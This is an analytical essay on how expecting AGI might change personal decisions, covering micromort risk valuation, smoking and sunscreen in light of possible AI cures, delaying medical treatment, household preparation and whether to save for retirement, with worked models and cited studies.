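The same post makes a speculative estimate for cryonics, the practice of preserving a body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope that future technology can revive it. Its author puts the chance that someone born around 2000 dies before AGI at 2%, the chance that the brain is then mostly intact at 25%, and the chance that a utopia arrives and manages to revive people at 10%. Multiplying the three:

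0.02 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, so the post concludes that failing to sign up costs around 500 micromorts.

A commenter pointed out that this treats cryonics unfairly. If the 10% is low because utopia is unlikely, the other precautions deserve the same discount, since a seatbelt also leads to a very long life only if things go well. The author agreed, and explained that ordinary micromorts measure the chance of dying before AGI, while the 500 for cryonics are "microutopias", which measure the chance of missing a utopia. Multiplying micromorts by the probability of utopia converts them to microutopias.

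The correction strengthens the case for cryonics. If the chance of a good outcome is 43%, avoiding one micromort gains 0.43 microutopias, so the 500 microutopias from cryonics are worth as much as avoiding about 1,160 micromorts. But avoiding a fatal crash saves an ordinary life even if no utopia comes, while cryonics gives nothing in that case. The 500 microutopias also cover the whole period before AGI. If that period is twenty years, they average 25 a year, which is half the post's figure for seatbelts and requires decades of fees.

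Age changes the result far more than the choice of units. An older man with a 40% chance of dying before AGI, and a 50% chance that his brain would then be intact, would gain 20,000 microutopias by the same method, forty times as many. But nobody has revived a preserved human, so the last factor, 10%, is a guess at any age. The commenter thought 10% was much too low if it meant the chance that revival is possible at all.

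### What if a million years are at stake?

Someone with fifty years left to live loses about 26 minutes of expected life for each micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). A day's skiing shortens her expected life by 18 minutes, which a keen skier will gladly accept. If AI would let her live for a million years, she would lose a year for each micromort and more than eight months for the day's skiing. The writer who built the survival model accepts this and concludes that a perfectly selfish person shouldn't ski, though someone who works on AI safety might still do so if it keeps them happy and productive. Another commenter thinks a million years is too low and suggests at least 10²⁰. Then even a one-in-a-billion risk of death would take away a hundred billion years of expected life.

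A 28-year-old who had never held a driving licence applied similar reasoning to cars. In 2018 road crashes killed about 11 in every 100,000 Americans. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, which is still about 11 per 100,000. If a life is worth $10 million, a common figure in American cost-benefit analysis, that risk costs roughly $1,000 a year. He assumed that a careful driver runs a quarter of that risk, so driving would cost him $250 a year, a fair price for the convenience.

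He then assumed a 10% chance of living another 100,000 years. With each year valued at $100,000, his life was worth $1 billion, and the risk of dying while driving cost him $25,000 a year. With a 50% chance of living a million years, that cost rose to more than $5 million a year, but he forgot to adjust for careful driving in this step. With that adjustment, it would be about $1.4 million.

A commenter objected that the $10 million reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, which depends on what they can afford, and not how much they value being alive. Nobody on an ordinary salary can spend $1.4 million a year on avoiding cars. The prospect of a very long life may persuade someone to take more precautions, but it doesn't raise her income or change which precautions reduce risk the most per dollar.

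The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why people spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer. A second kitchen adds little to a comfortable life, but another year in which to enjoy it adds a lot. In a simple version of their formula:

value of a year = b − 1/c

Here c is a person's yearly spending as a multiple of her current spending, and b is a constant. Suppose a year of life is worth four times her current yearly spending, so b is 5. If her spending doubles, the value of the year rises only from 4 to 4.5. But each extra dollar matters a quarter as much to her, so she would pay 4.5 times as much for the year.

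In this example, the value of a year can't rise above 5, only 25% more than today, however rich she becomes. So the wealth that AI might bring gives her little reason to be extremely cautious now. The case for extreme caution depends on how many extra years she might gain, and she has to pay for that caution out of today's income.

### Is every extra year worth as much as the last?

In the calculations about skiing and driving, the millionth year of life is worth as much as the next one. Anyone who reasoned this way would trade a certain thousand years for a 1% chance of a million, because 1% of a million is ten thousand, but few people would make that trade. A commenter on the driving question also rejected this way of counting, and suggested asking how much one would sacrifice for an extra 1% chance of living to see the transition.

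The answer depends very heavily on how quickly extra years lose value. The table uses the survival model's probabilities. It assumes that people who see ageing cured live for a million years, people killed by AGI have ten years left, and everyone else has fifty. These lifespans and the rates of decline are invented. Each entry is the harm of a micromort divided by its harm in an ordinary world. The last column lowers the chance of seeing ageing cured to 5% and raises the chance of death from AGI by the same amount.

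| Value of each further century, compared with the one before | 43% chance of a cure | 5% chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8,600 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.4 |
| 37% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

In the first row, a day's skiing is as bad as an ordinary 0.6% chance of death. In the second, it is as bad as about 6 micromorts, which is less than the risk of one parachute jump. In the third, it is about as bad as it ordinarily is.

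The danger of an AI catastrophe also matters much more in the lower rows. Someone who values all years equally should give up skiing even if she has only a 5% chance of reaching the cure, but for someone whose interest in extra centuries fades quickly, the same pessimism halves the expected loss from a micromort. One commenter on the driving question said he kept driving and seeing friends mainly because he could imagine taking strict precautions for years and then being killed by a rogue AI. Another pointed out that a treatment might not reach everyone who wants it, which further lowers the chance of being cured.

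We can't test which row is right, because nobody has lived that long. But the first row implies both that people should hardly leave the house and that they should gamble a thousand-year life on a long shot. A person can reject it and still expect AI to cure ageing. The second row seems a reasonable upper limit for most people. Riding a motorcycle 3,000 miles a year carries a risk of about 840 micromorts. Multiplied by nine, that is equivalent to an ordinary yearly risk of death of about 0.75%. It would make sense for her to give up the motorcycle and keep skiing.

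### Should a 75-year-old be more careful than a 25-year-old?

An American man of 25 has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year and can expect to live about fifty more years. A man of 75 has roughly a 4% chance of dying within a year and can expect to live about eleven more. Over ten years, about 2% of the younger men and around 40% of the older men will die.

Suppose that in ten years there is a 45% chance that AI adds a hundred healthy years to the life of everyone still alive, and a 35% chance that it kills everyone. The good outcome adds about 44 expected years for the younger man and 27 for the older man, who is less likely to survive the ten years. The catastrophe takes away about 14 expected years from the younger man and one from the older man. Overall, the younger man's expected remaining life rises from 50 years to 80, and the older man's from 11 to 37. The prospect of AGI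 therefore multiplies what the younger man has to lose by 1.6 and what the older man has to lose by more than three.

The older man has more reason to be careful, but a list of sudden dangers is less useful to him because his risk comes mostly from disease. At 75, he runs a risk of about 110 micromorts on an average day. A parachute jump adds as much risk as two hours of ordinary life at his age, but more than a day's worth for the younger man. The 75-year-old would do better to ask his doctor about his blood pressure than to give up driving to see his daughter. The drive adds a tiny risk compared with the one he runs at home, and without the visits he may lose much of what makes the years worth having.

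The older man also depends much more on how quickly the cures come. If AGI arrives in ten years but the treatments take another twenty, he would have to live to 105 to receive them, while the younger man would be 55.

### Preparing the household for disruption

A person can also prepare for the disruptive outcome. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios* is confident about standard emergency supplies and much more tentative about anything beyond them. That distinction is sensible because ordinary emergencies already justify the standard supplies.

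Offline backups are the clearest example of a precaution worth taking whether or not AGI comes. AI systems in 2026 can already help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software, and people also lose family photographs to theft, fires and forgotten passwords. In an afternoon, a household can copy the files it couldn't replace onto two drives, unplug both and keep one at a relative's house. Unplugging them matters because malicious software that reaches a computer can also damage the files on any drive connected to it. Drives fail with age, so someone should check them once a year.

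Much the same goes for food and water. The 2025 guide recommends at least two weeks' supply. Storms and power cuts are reason enough to keep that much, and the same supplies, along with some cash, would help if a cyberattack shut down the electricity or the shops' payment systems.

Expecting AGI matters more for expensive preparations, such as a year's supply of food or a house in the country. These help only in a severe disruption that the household survives. AGI may well make such a disruption more likely, but nobody can say by how much, and the money could instead pay off debts or cover several months without work. The guide's plan for leaving a crowded city is a cheaper compromise, because a family can agree on where it would go and how it would get there without buying anything.

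Privacy depends most on what future AI can do. Facial recognition already exists, but more capable systems could search years of old video for a particular person, and might identify her from the veins in her hand even if her face was covered. She can't wait for the threat to appear and then respond, as she could by changing a password, because thousands of strangers may already have copied the video. Someone who would be in danger if her government learned that she had attended a demonstration therefore has to weigh that risk before she goes, and she should assume that covering her face won't keep her anonymous permanently.

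## Does the prospect of AI cures make slow-acting health precautions pointless?

Smoking, strong sun and a poor diet do most of their harm decades later. Someone who expects AGI soon may see little point in giving up cigarettes at thirty to avoid lung cancer at sixty-five, because they expect AI to have cured it by then. This is the most tempting application of the replacement effect. People who make this argument don't usually recommend smoking, but they think the standard statistics overstate the risk to a young smoker. Whether they are right depends on when cures reach patients and how much harm smoking does before then.

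### Who predicts the cures?

In April 2025 an interviewer on *60 Minutes* asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether AI could end all disease. He thought it could, "maybe within the next decade or so", according to Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*. In early 2026 he spoke of a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, and Fortune (2026) described his hope of moving the search for drugs from the laboratory to computer simulation. That August he told staff he would spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug design, to help "finally cure diseases like cancer", in a message quoted in the blog post *Cure all disease* (2026).

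Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to be "relics of the past" in less than a decade "if we do this right", according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he counted from the arrival of powerful AI instead, arguing that biology might then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If such AI arrived in 2030, the cures would come between 2035 and 2040.

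Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drugmaker Vertex, calls these timelines "complete BS". NDTV reports that Vertex had about 50 AI companies search through 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a working drug on its own. AI that matches educated researchers might do far better than the tools Vertex tried. All three men also have a financial interest in the answer. The drugmakers' better argument is that finding a molecule is a small part of the work. Animal studies, human trials and regulators' reviews take up most of the 10 to 12 years needed to develop a drug.

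### From a molecule to a patient

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients, and can last two years. Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third. At those rates, about one drug in sixteen passes all three. If AI made every candidate safe enough to pass Phase 1, still only about one in eleven would pass all three.

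AI may be doing something like this already. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the few AI drugs to have reached trials tend to do better than others in Phase 1, but the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Its developer, Takeda, reports that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and expects the FDA's decision in early 2027. But Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval in early 2027 would come about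 seven years later. The pill would also enter a crowded market, according to Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025).

Rentosertib has a better claim to be an AI drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein it blocks and the molecule that blocks it. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a 12-week trial with 71 patients, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase 3 patient in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of that trial if all goes well, or about 2030.

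Isomorphic is further behind. In July 2025, its president told Fortune (2025) that human trials were near. A year later, no one had taken any of its drugs, though the company expected to start testing in people by the end of 2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. In November, when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced raising $5 billion, Hassabis still described its first drugs as on their way to trials.

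AGI could shorten some of these steps. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers could plan better trials, recruit patients faster and organise factories. They might also find ways to show that a drug is safe without testing it on people, if regulators accepted the evidence. Someone who would otherwise expect a cure for cancer in 2200 could then expect one in 2040, even after five years of trials. Those five years would be a short delay for humanity, but a smoker who fell ill in 2036 could die before the trials finished.

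The Covid vaccines show how fast development and approval can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Developers had a short illness to study, huge numbers of people at risk and governments willing to pay for factories in advance. But a trial of a drug to prevent lung cancer would take years, because enough people in the comparison group would have to fall ill.

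Approval doesn't guarantee access either. Since about 2014 doctors have had pills that cure more than nine in ten cases of hepatitis C in a few months. The World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report 2024* estimates that only 20% of people with the infection had received treatment by the end of 2022. Many couldn't afford it, and most didn't know they were infected. A well-insured American who sees a doctor every year would wait less, but she should still add some years to any forecast of when a cure will exist.

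### One micromort for seven cigarettes

The post that ranks sudden dangers in micromorts also estimates the lifetime risk from smoking and drinking, at one micromort for every 1.4 cigarettes or half a litre of wine. It then assumes that AGI will arrive in ten years and remove all later health risks. Since the harm would otherwise build up over about fifty years, the post divides the risk by five and concludes that it takes 7.5 cigarettes or 2.5 litres of wine to reach one micromort.

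Multiplying 1.4 by five gives 7, not 7.5, though this makes little difference. A person who smokes 20 a day would incur about 3 micromorts a day, or 1,040 a year, instead of 5,200. That is more risk than riding a motorcycle 3,000 miles a year.

The post makes a larger error with alcohol. It concludes that a severe alcoholic runs "a few micromorts a day", but at 2.5 litres of wine per micromort, three micromorts would take ten bottles a day. The original figure for wine, which the physicist Richard Wilson published in 1979, counts only deaths from cirrhosis of the liver. Cirrhosis develops slowly, so a cure could arrive in time. But alcohol also kills through falls, poisoning and car crashes, and it makes no sense to divide the risk of those deaths by five.

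### A thirty-year-old smoker

Jha and colleagues (2013), in *21st-Century Hazards of Smoking and Benefits of Cessation in the United States*, tracked deaths among about 200,000 American adults. Among women, 70% of those who had never smoked could expect to survive from 25 to 79, compared with 38% of smokers. For men, the figures were 61% and 26%. Smokers lost more than ten years of life on average. People who quit between 25 and 34 regained about ten years, those who quit between 35 and 44 about nine, and those who quit between 45 and 54 about six.

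The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how much a thirty-year-old smoker would lose before cures arrived, compared with someone who has never smoked. It averages the results for men and women, and assumes that death rates double with every eight years of age, that smokers die at 2.7 times the rate of others, and that the cures undo all the damage from smoking.

| Cures arrive in | Extra chance that the smoker dies first | Years lost if the cures leave lifespans as they are | Years lost if survivors live another century |
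|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 25 years | 7% | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 50 years | 34% | 9 | 39 |

If cures come in ten years, the argument for worrying less is largely right. Smoking would shorten her life by about seven months, instead of the ten years she would lose in an ordinary world. If cures come in 25 years, she loses a quarter of those ten years, and if they come in 50, she loses nearly all of them. The last column adds the stakes effect, because a smoker who dies at 53 could miss the extra century by two years.

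She doesn't know which row will apply to her. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that cures arrive in ten years, 30% in 25 years, 20% in 50 years and 20% that they never arrive. Even if the cures leave lifespans as they are, she should expect to lose about 4.8 years of life to smoking. The two slowest outcomes account for 3.8 of those years, although she gives them only a 40% chance combined.

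By the same estimate, the post's factor of five is about right for a thirty-year-old who will have cures at forty. If she smokes 20 a day for fifty years, the extra deaths work out at one micromort for every 1.1 cigarettes. Over the first ten years, the rate is one for every 5.6, so the ratio is almost exactly five. That factor doesn't apply to other cases. If she has to wait 25 years for cures, the rate is one micromort for every 2.7 cigarettes. For a sixty-year-old who has smoked all his life, the extra deaths over the next ten years work out at about two micromorts per cigarette. Some of that risk comes from past smoking, which he can't undo, but he has far less reason than the thirty-year-old to rely on a future cure.

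Estimating harm per cigarette can also mislead light smokers. *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* (Hackshaw et al., 2018) combined 141 studies and found that smoking one cigarette a day carries around half the extra risk of heart disease and stroke that smoking 20 does. Someone who cuts down from 20 to one while waiting for AGI therefore keeps much of the added risk of heart disease, one of the conditions most likely to kill her before fifty.

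A smoker might plan to keep smoking for now and quit at forty if no cures have appeared. Going by Jha's figures, if she did quit then, she would lose only about a year of life even without the cures. But *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank et al., 2024) reports that about half of American smokers tried to quit in 2022 and fewer than 9% succeeded. If every smoker had that chance of succeeding each year, about 40% would still be smoking ten years later. So she may end up smoking for much longer than she intends.

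Quitting also brings benefits that don't depend on medicine in 2050. She would breathe more easily on the stairs, have fewer chest infections and, at a pack a day, save around $3,000 a year at American prices. She faces some hard weeks and perhaps several failed attempts, but even the seven months of life in the most optimistic row seem worth that effort.

### How soon does sunscreen help?

Researchers have tested sunscreen in a randomised trial, which is rare for a precaution people take over a lifetime. In 1992 they assigned 1,621 adults in Nambour, a town in Queensland, either to put sunscreen on their heads and arms every day or to go on using it as they liked. Over four and a half years, the daily group developed about 40% fewer squamous-cell tumours, a common skin cancer that is usually curable. The groups did not differ in basal-cell tumours, which are even more common.

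A difference in melanoma, the most dangerous of the three, took longer to appear. *Reduced Melanoma After Regular Sunscreen Use* (Green and colleagues, 2011) counted new cases until 2006, ten years after the trial ended. There were 11 in the daily group and 22 in the other. The numbers are small, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was proportionally larger for invasive melanomas, which have grown deeper into the skin, with 3 cases in the daily group and 11 in the other.

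These results weaken the claim that sunscreen helps only in old age. Some of the benefit appeared within five years and more within fifteen, among people whose average age was about fifty and who had already had decades of sun exposure. A cure that arrived in 2040 would be too late to spare someone like them an operation in 2035.

The absolute benefit was modest, however. Daily sunscreen prevented about 14 melanomas per thousand people over roughly 14 years, in a place with one of the highest skin cancer rates in the world. An office worker in Manchester would gain much less. If she dislikes sunscreen and expects good treatments by 2045, she could reasonably skip it on an ordinary spring day, though many doctors would say she doesn't need it then anyway. She would still want it on a beach holiday, if only to avoid sunburn.

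### Should patients wait for a cure?

People who expect AGI also apply this reasoning to illness. They advise patients not to regard any condition as permanent and to prioritise staying alive over risky treatments that might cure them today. One prediction is that most paralysed people who are now middle-aged or younger will walk again.

In an example with invented numbers, a forty-year-old man has severe back pain and values a year with it at 70% of a healthy year. A surgeon offers an operation with a 60% chance of curing him and a 2% chance of killing him. Without AI cures, he has forty years left, and the operation gains him the equivalent of 6.6 healthy years on average. If AI is certain to cure his back in ten years and give him another healthy century, the operation loses him 0.3 healthy years on average. He should wait only if he is at least about 95% sure of both. If the cure would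 fix his back but not extend his life, he should have the operation even if the cure is certain.

The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the operation is. If it has a 10% chance of killing him, a one-in-three chance of the cure and the extra century is enough to make waiting better. The advice to stay alive is therefore a good reason to put off very dangerous treatments, especially for a patient whose condition is tolerable, but few people should turn down a routine operation because of it.

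Doctors have sometimes recommended waiting for a better treatment. Around 2012, many specialists told hepatitis C patients with little liver damage to wait for new pills rather than start the standard treatment, which took up to a year, had severe side effects and often failed. The disease usually progresses slowly, doctors could monitor the liver, and the new drugs were already doing well in late trials. A patient waiting for AGI to repair a spinal cord has no comparable treatment in late trials, so she has much less reason to refuse something that would help now.

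Waiting does the most harm when the illness gets worse in the meantime. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna et al., 2020) found that each four-week delay in surgery raised the risk of death by about 6% to 8% across several cancers. Someone with an early tumour would take a serious risk by waiting even a few months for a better treatment, let alone ten years. Glaucoma progresses more slowly, but it destroys nerve fibres that no one yet knows how to replace, and daily eye drops can slow the loss. A person who expects a cure for blindness in 2045 still has good reason to use the drops, because the cure may work better on an eye that has some sight left. Similarly, someone with a spinal injury who keeps up her physiotherapy will have stronger bones and muscles if a repair becomes possible.

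Hope can also do harm. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith et al., 2009) followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag outside the body. Those whose colostomies were permanent grew more satisfied with their lives, while those who expected surgeons to reverse the operation did not. The patients weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and six months is short. But the study suggests that a newly paralysed man who spends years waiting to walk again may be slower to adapt his house, return to work or take up a sport he can play in a wheelchair. He can do all of these things and still think he will probably walk one day.

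## Should someone who expects AGI save less for retirement?

In January 2026 Elon Musk said on the *Moonshots* podcast that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement", because it wouldn't matter in 10 or 20 years. He expects AI and robots to do almost all work. Output would then grow faster than the money supply, prices would fall, and everyone would have a "universal high income", according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He also thinks that within five years people without savings will get better medical care than exists today, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

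Musk's claim that this would follow if "any of the things that we've said are true" is too strong. He had also said that AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs, that the transition would bring social unrest, and that people would probably live significantly longer. Someone who loses her job to AI before any universal income exists needs her savings more, and so does someone who lives to 110.

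He admitted that he hadn't worked out how the universal income would function. In January his best guess was that falling prices would make taxes and transfers unnecessary. By April he was proposing cheques from the federal government, according to Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026). Those payments would depend on approval from Congress as well as on progress in robotics.

In late October several outlets reported that Musk had called saving "pointless". This was a new remark, made on X on 29 October in reply to a user who wasn't stressing over "questionable financial decisions". NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future* (2026) reports it separately from the January interview. The post left out the condition he had given in January, and IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* points out that he didn't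 say when or how the abundance would arrive. He had made much the same claim in December 2025, when he told the investor Ray Dalio that there would be no poverty "and so no need to save money", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Says AI Will End Poverty, Making Savings Obsolete*.

### How economists and planners replied

Most of those who responded to Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement told people to keep saving. The Wharton professor Olivia Mitchell called the advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Dean Anderson, founder of the investment firm Kernel Wealth, called it poor advice and a major risk for most people in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). Anderson earns his living from people who save, but Musk has little to lose if he is wrong,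 since Bloomberg recently put his fortune at $924 billion.

Allison Schrager gave a fuller answer in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. She considered four possible futures. If AI resembles railways or electricity, share prices will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is more powerful than that and cures cancer, people will have more years of retirement to pay for, and the wages of human carers will probably go up. If AI disappoints, the stock market may fall and take years to recover. Musk would be right only if AI kills everyone, and she didn't think this possibility should dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

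Her case is strongest for the first and third futures. In the second, she assumes that a longer life means a longer retirement, but people who are healthy at eighty might go on working if there were still jobs for them. She also doesn't consider that the government might pay everyone a generous income. She suggests ignoring the possibility of catastrophe but gives no probability for it. That is reasonable for a reader who puts it at 1%, but one who puts it at 30% has good reason to save somewhat less.

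Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, asks instead what happens to a single household. If AI cuts a worker's monthly bills by 100 dirhams, but her employer gives her fewer shifts and she takes home 400 dirhams less, she is 300 dirhams worse off each month, even if the economy as a whole has grown. If she works in the United Arab Emirates and plans to retire abroad, she doesn't know which country would owe her a universal income. By the time she finds out what rent and care will cost her, she may have only a few working years left to catch up on her savings.

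### What would make savings worthless?

People who want to save less rely on three different arguments, and Musk's remarks mix two of them.

The simplest argument for saving less is that a catastrophe could prevent people from ever using their savings. A 15% chance of catastrophe before retirement lowers the expected value of a pension by about 15%. This argument justifies saving nothing only if catastrophe is close to certain.

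Abundance is the replacement effect applied to money. It makes a pension unnecessary only if it reaches people who own nothing, through very low prices or payments from the state. Robots could make blocks of flats much cheaper to build, as Varghese says, but the rent near a particular school would still depend on how many homes there are and how many people want them. Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless*, puts the average American state pension at $2,095 a month, or about $1,892 after the standard Medicare premium. Someone paying rent out of that would still feel poor even if food and electricity were free.

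The third argument is that money will stop working. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, describes a future in which savings and investments could be irrelevant within a few decades. Abundance alone would not bring this about, because even an enormous supply of goods is finite, and as long as many people and companies trade with one another, they need prices to settle who gets what. Prices might disappear if a single AI system planned the whole economy, but few people expect that to happen by the time they retire. Musk himself told the podcast that the currency of the future would be "wattage", which people could still own or lack.

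A pension also usually holds shares and bonds, and sometimes property, rather than cash. If the dollar collapsed, a share in a power company would still be a claim on that company's profits, as long as courts kept enforcing it. Falling prices are a poor reason to think that money will lose its function. If prices fell by 90%, she might need less money, but savings of $50,000 would buy what $500,000 buys today.

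### What would make savings more valuable?

The most practical reason to save more is that AI may lower wages long before it lowers rents. A 35-year-old who plans to save $10,000 a year until she is 65 expects to make thirty payments. If she loses her job to AI at 41, she will have made only six, and she will have to start living on them. Todd advises building up large savings because of this risk. She would need savings she can withdraw at 41, which a pension may not allow.

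Another reason is that AI could make investments grow very fast. Machines that do the work of people would earn large profits for their owners, and a fund that tracks the whole stock market already includes many of the likely owners. Such a fund would also do well in the same futures in which its holder is most likely to lose her job. Varghese notes, however, that competition might lower prices, so that the gains go to customers instead.

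High returns can be a reason to save more or to save less. If each dollar saved will grow tenfold, saving is a better deal, but a saver also needs to put away fewer dollars to live well in old age. Which effect is larger depends on her other income and how badly she wants to avoid a poor old age. If investors broadly expected such growth, today's interest rates should also reflect it.

One commenter in a discussion of retirement accounts suggested a more dramatic reason to save. He imagined that a cure for ageing might appear first in a lightly regulated country, at a price of a few million dollars, and reach American patients ten years later. A person without savings could die in between. Another commenter replied that a pension would save her only under narrow conditions. The cure would have to arrive shortly before she died, at a price she could afford with the pension but not without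 it. The first commenter thought the window could last ten years or more. But few people could turn ordinary pension contributions into several million dollars by then.

### Would owners keep a lasting advantage?

The most ambitious argument for saving comes from an online essay. It argues that money will still matter after AGI, and that AI will make capital (money and physical assets such as data centres) a substitute for nearly every kind of human work.

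Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX started two years later with much less money and overtook it. Rich people struggle to recognise talent, there is little of it to hire, and the best people often care about something other than pay. AI would remove all these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher, and a poor founder could no longer beat a rich one by being cleverer.

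The author also thinks that ordinary people would lose their influence over governments. Since the industrial revolution, states have competed partly by educating their people and giving them some freedom, because a skilled workforce made the country strong. Workers could also pressure governments by striking. Once AI runs the economy and the army, a government could ignore workers without losing power. It would also be unlikely to share out wealth equally, since large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states. People might therefore keep roughly the position they held when AI took over, and so might their children.

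This explains well why ownership could matter more, but it is much weaker as advice to an office worker about her pension. The author was mostly worried about society as a whole and said he would be sad if the essay led a reader to take a job in finance, although he thought it raised the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years.

He also expects that sufficiently fast growth would create enough wealth to end poverty. He estimates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would need to double 16 times before the gift could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take four years in an economy that doubled every three months. A person could then live comfortably without a pension, even if they were permanently powerless.

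A small shareholder owns her shares because courts and governments enforce her claim to them. If the argument is right and governments no longer have any reason to care about ordinary people, they also have little reason to protect ordinary people's shares. Her savings would help her only if those in power still protected her property while ignoring her vote and her work. That may happen, since the rich would want strong property laws for themselves, but it is a weak reason to give up a great deal today.

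The case is better for things that will stay scarce. Land doesn't become more plentiful when AI improves, so owning a home protects against high rents whether the world is rich or poor.

### The Italian holiday

Levin advised taking the family trip to Italy and claimed that people in their thirties or younger would usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050. A commenter objected that $1,000 invested now might be worth $1,000,000 in 2040, when there would be far better things to buy. The commenter added that by 2050 it might be worth a trillion dollars and pay for a fraction of a galaxy.

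Levin replied that such returns are possible but that most people have no investment they should expect to produce them. A thousandfold gain by 2040 would require about 64% annual growth for fourteen years. He added that people run out of things to want. Someone who has replaced every toilet in the house with a better one won't buy more when the price falls again. Eventually, he argued, time becomes scarcer than money, as it already has for billionaires. He also expected governments to restrict what the rich could buy, for example by making some famous paintings public property.

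His best reply was that a modest investor could end up with galaxies only if wealth were concentrated enough to shut out the billions of people who own no shares, but not so concentrated that the very rich could shut her out too. He thought it highly unlikely that having $107,500, or even $300,000, instead of $100,000 when growth took off would measurably change what she could one day own beyond the solar system.

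The two disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter accepted that young people shouldn't save for a retirement in a world like that of 2026, and Levin accepted that saving can give people more flexibility in the near term. The commenter mostly wanted money so that he could stop working, and said that little else he could buy in 2026 would improve his life much. He therefore considered the trip a poor purchase whatever happened with AI. Another commenter pointed out that people outside the United States may need savings more, because their governments would have no giant AI companies to tax.

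Neither side worked out what the trip costs in an ordinary world. If a 35-year-old instead invested the $7,500 at 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $32,000 when she was 65. That is a noticeable sum, but it wouldn't decide whether she can retire. If she took the same trip every year for ten years, she would give up about $250,000. Levin's argument justifies one trip, but not one every year.

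### Should people save in proportion to the chance of an ordinary world?

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who puts that chance at 40% and would otherwise save $10,000 a year would save $4,000 under this rule.

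A small model shows how well this works. Suppose a woman divides her wealth between now and old age, and has no other income. Her utility is logarithmic, which means that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has half as much to spend. If she saves a share s of her wealth, and p is the chance that her savings will be of use to her, she should choose s to make this as large as possible:

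ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s)

The best share is:

s = p ÷ (1 + p)

If she is certain of an ordinary future, p is 1 and she saves half her wealth. If p is 0.4, she saves 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 28.6%. That is 57% of the normal amount, so her saving falls by less than p does.

The proportional rule makes her save too little because each saved dollar becomes more valuable to her as she saves less. Under the rule, she would save 20% of her wealth and spend 80% now. If the world then stayed ordinary, she would have a quarter as much to live on in old age as when she was young, so each extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her. Even after allowing for the 60% chance that she never needs it, a dollar saved would do 1.6 times as much good as a dollar spent now. She should save more until the two are equal, which happens when she saves 28.6% of her wealth.

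The result depends on the assumptions, though. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Share saved if an ordinary world is certain | Share saved if its chance is 40% | Second as a percentage of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal periods and no other income | 50% | 28.6% | 57% |
| Old age lasts half as long as working life | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
| A state pension adds a fifth of her present wealth | 40% | 14.3% | 36% |
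| A dollar is worth four times as much, not twice, when she has half as much | 50% | 38.7% | 77% |
| A further 20% chance that savings are just as useful after AGI | 50% | 37.5% | 75% |

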